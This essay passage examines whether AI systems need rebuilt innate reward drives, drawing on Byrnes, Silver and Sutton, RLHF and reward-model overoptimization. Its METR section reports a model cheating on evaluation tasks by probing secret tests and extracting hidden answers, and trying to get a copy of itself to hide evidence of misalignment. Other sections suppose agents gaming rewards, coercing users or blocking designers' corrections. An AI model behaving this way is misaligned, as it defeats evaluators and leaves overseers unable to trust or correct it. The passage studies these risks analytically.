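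A learner can find out from recordings what people want without wanting it too. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) imagines an observer who sees a man called Ahmed queuing for ice cream. The observer learns that Ahmed wants ice cream and that people who queue get some, but this is no reason to join the queue unless the observer already likes ice cream or likes doing what Ahmed does.

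Engineers could try to infer the reward behind a behaviour, which AI researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. But many rewards fit the same behaviour. For example, a recording of the rats in the salt experiment before their injections would have suggested that rats always dislike strong salt.

### How many drives would a machine need?

Chen and Macosko compare the brain's reward circuitry to "business logic", the part of a company's software that handles tax codes and other special rules, which programmers have to write one by one. They think the brain has hundreds of small circuits of this kind. They cite experiments on rodents in which stimulating particular groups of cells produced thirst, itching, nausea or the effects of social isolation. In a few patients, stimulation deep in the brain has produced despair, shame or extreme generosity.

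They argue that today's AI models resemble only the learning part of the brain. They suggest that the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend, may therefore arise partly because these models lack the brain's many opposing objectives. But the number of circuits in a brain is a poor guide to how many an AI would need, because a program without a body has no use for circuits that control swallowing or itching.

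Having many drives doesn't prevent bad results either. Chen and Macosko themselves point out that people overeat sugar, and that caribou still time their migration by the length of the day, even though warming has changed when the plants they eat grow.

The code could also be short, though that wouldn't make it easy to rebuild. In the interview with Marblestone, Patel suggests that each reward might take one line of a programming language, so a thousand of them would need little space. Marblestone agrees that the brain's solution could be compact, but says the rules are specific to a species and its situations.

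Byrnes thinks that, for competence alone, the simplest reward function for a powerful AI might contain only curiosity and a drive to pay attention to people, including their speech. Curiosity by itself might leave the machine studying the colours of pebbles, or running a simple program that produces endless complicated patterns. Cannell, who thinks bigger brains need to inherit less, doubts that the drive to pay attention to people is necessary. He expects that a reward for having more influence over the future would direct the learner towards useful things. Neither has built such a machine, so both proposals are guesses.

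They do agree that a machine could be highly competent without compassion, and that compassion needs extra circuitry. Byrnes doesn't know how much, but he thinks two or three innate reactions might reproduce most of what matters in human social behaviour, with hundreds of others adding only details.

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) go further than either of them on competence. They hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities can all be understood as serving to maximise reward. If so, even a simple goal might be enough to produce these abilities in a complicated world, because reaching it would require many skills.

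OpenAI's work on the video game Dota 2 supports Byrnes's argument that specific rewards can help even a learner that could eventually manage without them. The researchers built the reward from several signals in the game, using weights that expert players chose at the start and changed only a handful of times. A system rewarded only for winning still learned, but about ten times more slowly, and its progress partly stalled midway, so engineers might still want the extra rewards.

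### What language models get from text

The best reason to think engineers needn't rebuild human drives is that language models acquire much human behaviour without them. A language model that predicts the next letter of a sentence can write the sentence by repeatedly adding the letter it predicts. If it learns from millions of examples how a sympathetic person replies to bad news, it can reply the same way, although nobody has rewarded it for sympathy.

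Byrnes accepts that when a language model acts kindly, this is some evidence that it isn't hiding hostile intentions, because its habits come from people. He points out that human brains work differently. Seeing someone skateboard doesn't send commands to the observer's legs, and people are more likely to take up skateboarding if they admire the skateboarder than if they despise him.

Developers then adjust the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which they will prefer. In the usual version, the probability that they prefer answer A to answer B is

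P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The language model then trains to produce answers with high scores. Designers don't have to define a good answer this way, only recognise one. Chen and Macosko note that the method often lowers scores on some standard tests, although people rate the resulting models as much more useful and safer.

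A reward model is only an approximation, and training can exploit its mistakes. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this by letting one large reward model stand in for human judgement and training smaller ones to imitate it. They then generated many answers to each question and kept the one that a smaller model scored highest. The true quality of the chosen answers roughly followed

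quality = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far this selection has moved the answers from the original model's, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. Quality rises at first, peaks at d = α/2β and then falls, even though the smaller model's scores keep rising. A slightly wrong reward can therefore be useful under light pressure and harmful under heavy pressure.

Tasks with checkable answers avoid some of this trouble. AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for mathematics, started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more with the help of a program that checks proofs. Engineers don't need to rebuild a mathematician's love of elegant ideas if the proof checker supplies enough reward, but they have no equivalent checker for kindness.

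### Can machines find the rewards themselves?

People also don't have to write every training signal by hand. In 2023 Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues presented Eureka, in which a language model writes a reward function as a short program. A simulated robot trains with that reward, and the language model uses the results to improve it. In 2025 Junhyuk Oh and colleagues used a network to discover a learning rule by training many agents in many environments. The network learned what targets to set for the agents' predictions and actions, a job that researchers normally do.

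These methods make rewards for competence look easier to rebuild than the brain's complexity would suggest. But both need a score that somebody has already supplied. Eureka needs a measure of whether the robot succeeded, and Oh's agents received rewards from their environments. In Singh, Lewis and Barto's formula for the best reward function, this score is the fitness F. A computer can try thousands of reward functions if it can calculate F at the end of each simulated life.

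For concern about others, F would have to measure whether the machine cares about people, including when nobody is watching. Byrnes points out that engineers can only punish an AI for the lies they detect. The AI may learn to avoid lying or to avoid getting caught, and both earn the same reward during training.

He accepts that trial and error will be necessary to set the strengths of a machine's social drives, because people with extreme versions of them tend to have serious problems. But a test in a simulated world could be misleading. For example, an AI that learned compassion among other AIs might be indifferent to humans.

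Evolution had no direct measure of compassion either. It selected for surviving offspring, and compassion presumably helped parents and groups raise them. Engineers could try to copy that process, but they would need a simulated society in which real concern did better than a good imitation.

### A model that cheats on its tests

Even competence can be hard to score when the model being tested looks for loopholes. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

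METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its early submissions that revealed information about the secret tests its final answer had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends enormously on what METR does with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
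|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Excluding the cheating also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It concluded from other test scores and the long-term trend that Sol wasn't significantly beyond the best existing models.

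A reward for passing tests could easily teach a model to look for loopholes, since an undetected cheat gets the same reward as an honest solution. But METR tested a finished model and didn't trace its cheating to particular rewards in training. METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR reports that this review didn't change its conclusions.

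Byrnes had expected this kind of problem to be easy to fix for now. In a comment on his 2025 post, he predicted that AI companies would very soon correct the dishonesty of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, because they could detect and penalise flagrant lying. Yet METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The quick correction hadn't happened, though this one comparison doesn't show that the problem is getting worse everywhere.

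METR found the openness of Sol's misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had avoided penalising what the model wrote in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, so the model had less reason to disguise its intentions there. If a later model misbehaves much less, METR will have to ask whether it has improved or learned to hide the evidence. Hiding is plausible because OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

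### The "Era of Experience" dispute

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, expect rewards to become far more important. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI systems can't go far beyond human knowledge if people judge their ideas in advance. A cook who judges a cake recipe before anyone bakes it may reject something original and delicious. Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences, such as whether people who eat the cake enjoy it.

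They suggest a reward that adapts to each user. In a simplified version, the agent's reward is

r = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ

where each g is a measurement from the world and each w is its weight. For a user who wants to get fitter, the measurements might be heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The agent learns to increase r, while a second learning process adjusts the weights to make the user more satisfied. A little human feedback could then guide a great deal of learning.

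Silver and Sutton think this would also make mistakes easier to correct. If an AI with the goal of making paperclips began to worry people, the second process could change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people revise the goals they set for one another, and admit that changing the reward doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

Byrnes replies that an agent could raise each of these measurements in ways nobody wants. It could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise. If satisfaction counts too, the agent could threaten the user into reporting it. He compares the possible weightings to a "snake pit", because a clever way of choosing between them doesn't help if they are all dangerous.

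Byrnes agrees that correcting rewards by trial and error works today. For example, an AI playing a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect power-ups because this scored more than finishing the race. The designers can switch such an AI off, change the reward and start again. He expects this to fail once an AI can predict that its designers will interfere with its plans and can act to prevent it. People do something similar when they refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to come to crave it.

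Byrnes is right that feedback can't reliably correct an agent that can control the feedback. His claim that every weighting is dangerous is less certain, because his examples assume an agent powerful enough to pursue each measurement to an extreme. A weaker agent might improve somebody's fitness well, and Byrnes expects such systems to be profitable for quite a while. The two sides disagree mainly about whether people will notice the warning signs while they can still act on them, and nobody has tested an agent capable enough to settle this.

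Silver and Sutton's proposal could rebuild rewards for many specific tasks, but Byrnes wants a reward that makes an agent value kindness for its own sake, so that it has no wish to threaten the user. He thinks human brains show that such rewards are possible and that a solution for AI probably exists, but he doesn't have one. He stresses that his warning applies to agents that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning, and much less to models that get most of it from text. How hard it is to rebuild innate concern may therefore depend on how the AI is trained.

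### Could engineers search for a schedule?

Schedules look easier to rebuild than social rewards, because scientists can watch children develop. Lu and colleagues, for example, based most of their simulated infant vision on measurements of real people. A network that gets the wrong schedule usually just performs badly, and its designers can start again.

Engineers can also test a developmental schedule far more quickly than evolution could. If a small network takes an hour to train, 100 computers can try 2,400 schedules in a day. In 2017 Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind introduced a more efficient method called population-based training. Many networks train side by side, and every so often the weaker ones copy the weights and settings of the stronger ones, then change the settings slightly. Because the settings can change during training, the method finds a schedule in roughly the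 time one network takes to train, although it needs enough computers for the whole population.

This method's weakness is that it favours changes that help early. If a blurry start made a network worse at recognising sharp pictures for the first half of training but better by the end, the search would probably discard the blurry start at the first comparison. Developmental schedules often have delayed benefits, so engineers may have to train every network to the end before comparing results, which takes much more computation.

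Cost is also a problem with the largest AI models, because few developers can afford to train such a model hundreds of times. They could search for a good schedule using small models, but a schedule that helps a small model may not help a large one. In Elgaar and Amiri's experiments on the order of training text, the gains were smaller for larger models.

A fuller copy of human development would be harder to find if Marblestone is right that the brain uses many loss functions at different stages. He tells Patel that AI researchers tend to prefer a single simple one. Ten loss functions can be ordered in 10!, or about 3.6 million, ways, and the length of each stage would also have to be chosen. A search wouldn't need to try every order, since many would give similar results and some signals obviously depend on others. For example, a child can't learn much from where its mother is looking until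 it can find her eyes.

Engineers could plausibly find good schedules for vision or language with little compute, because a test can score the finished network. This is much less plausible for the timing of social drives. Before engineers could search for the best age to switch on a desire for approval, they would need code for that desire and a way to tell whether the resulting adult cared about anyone.
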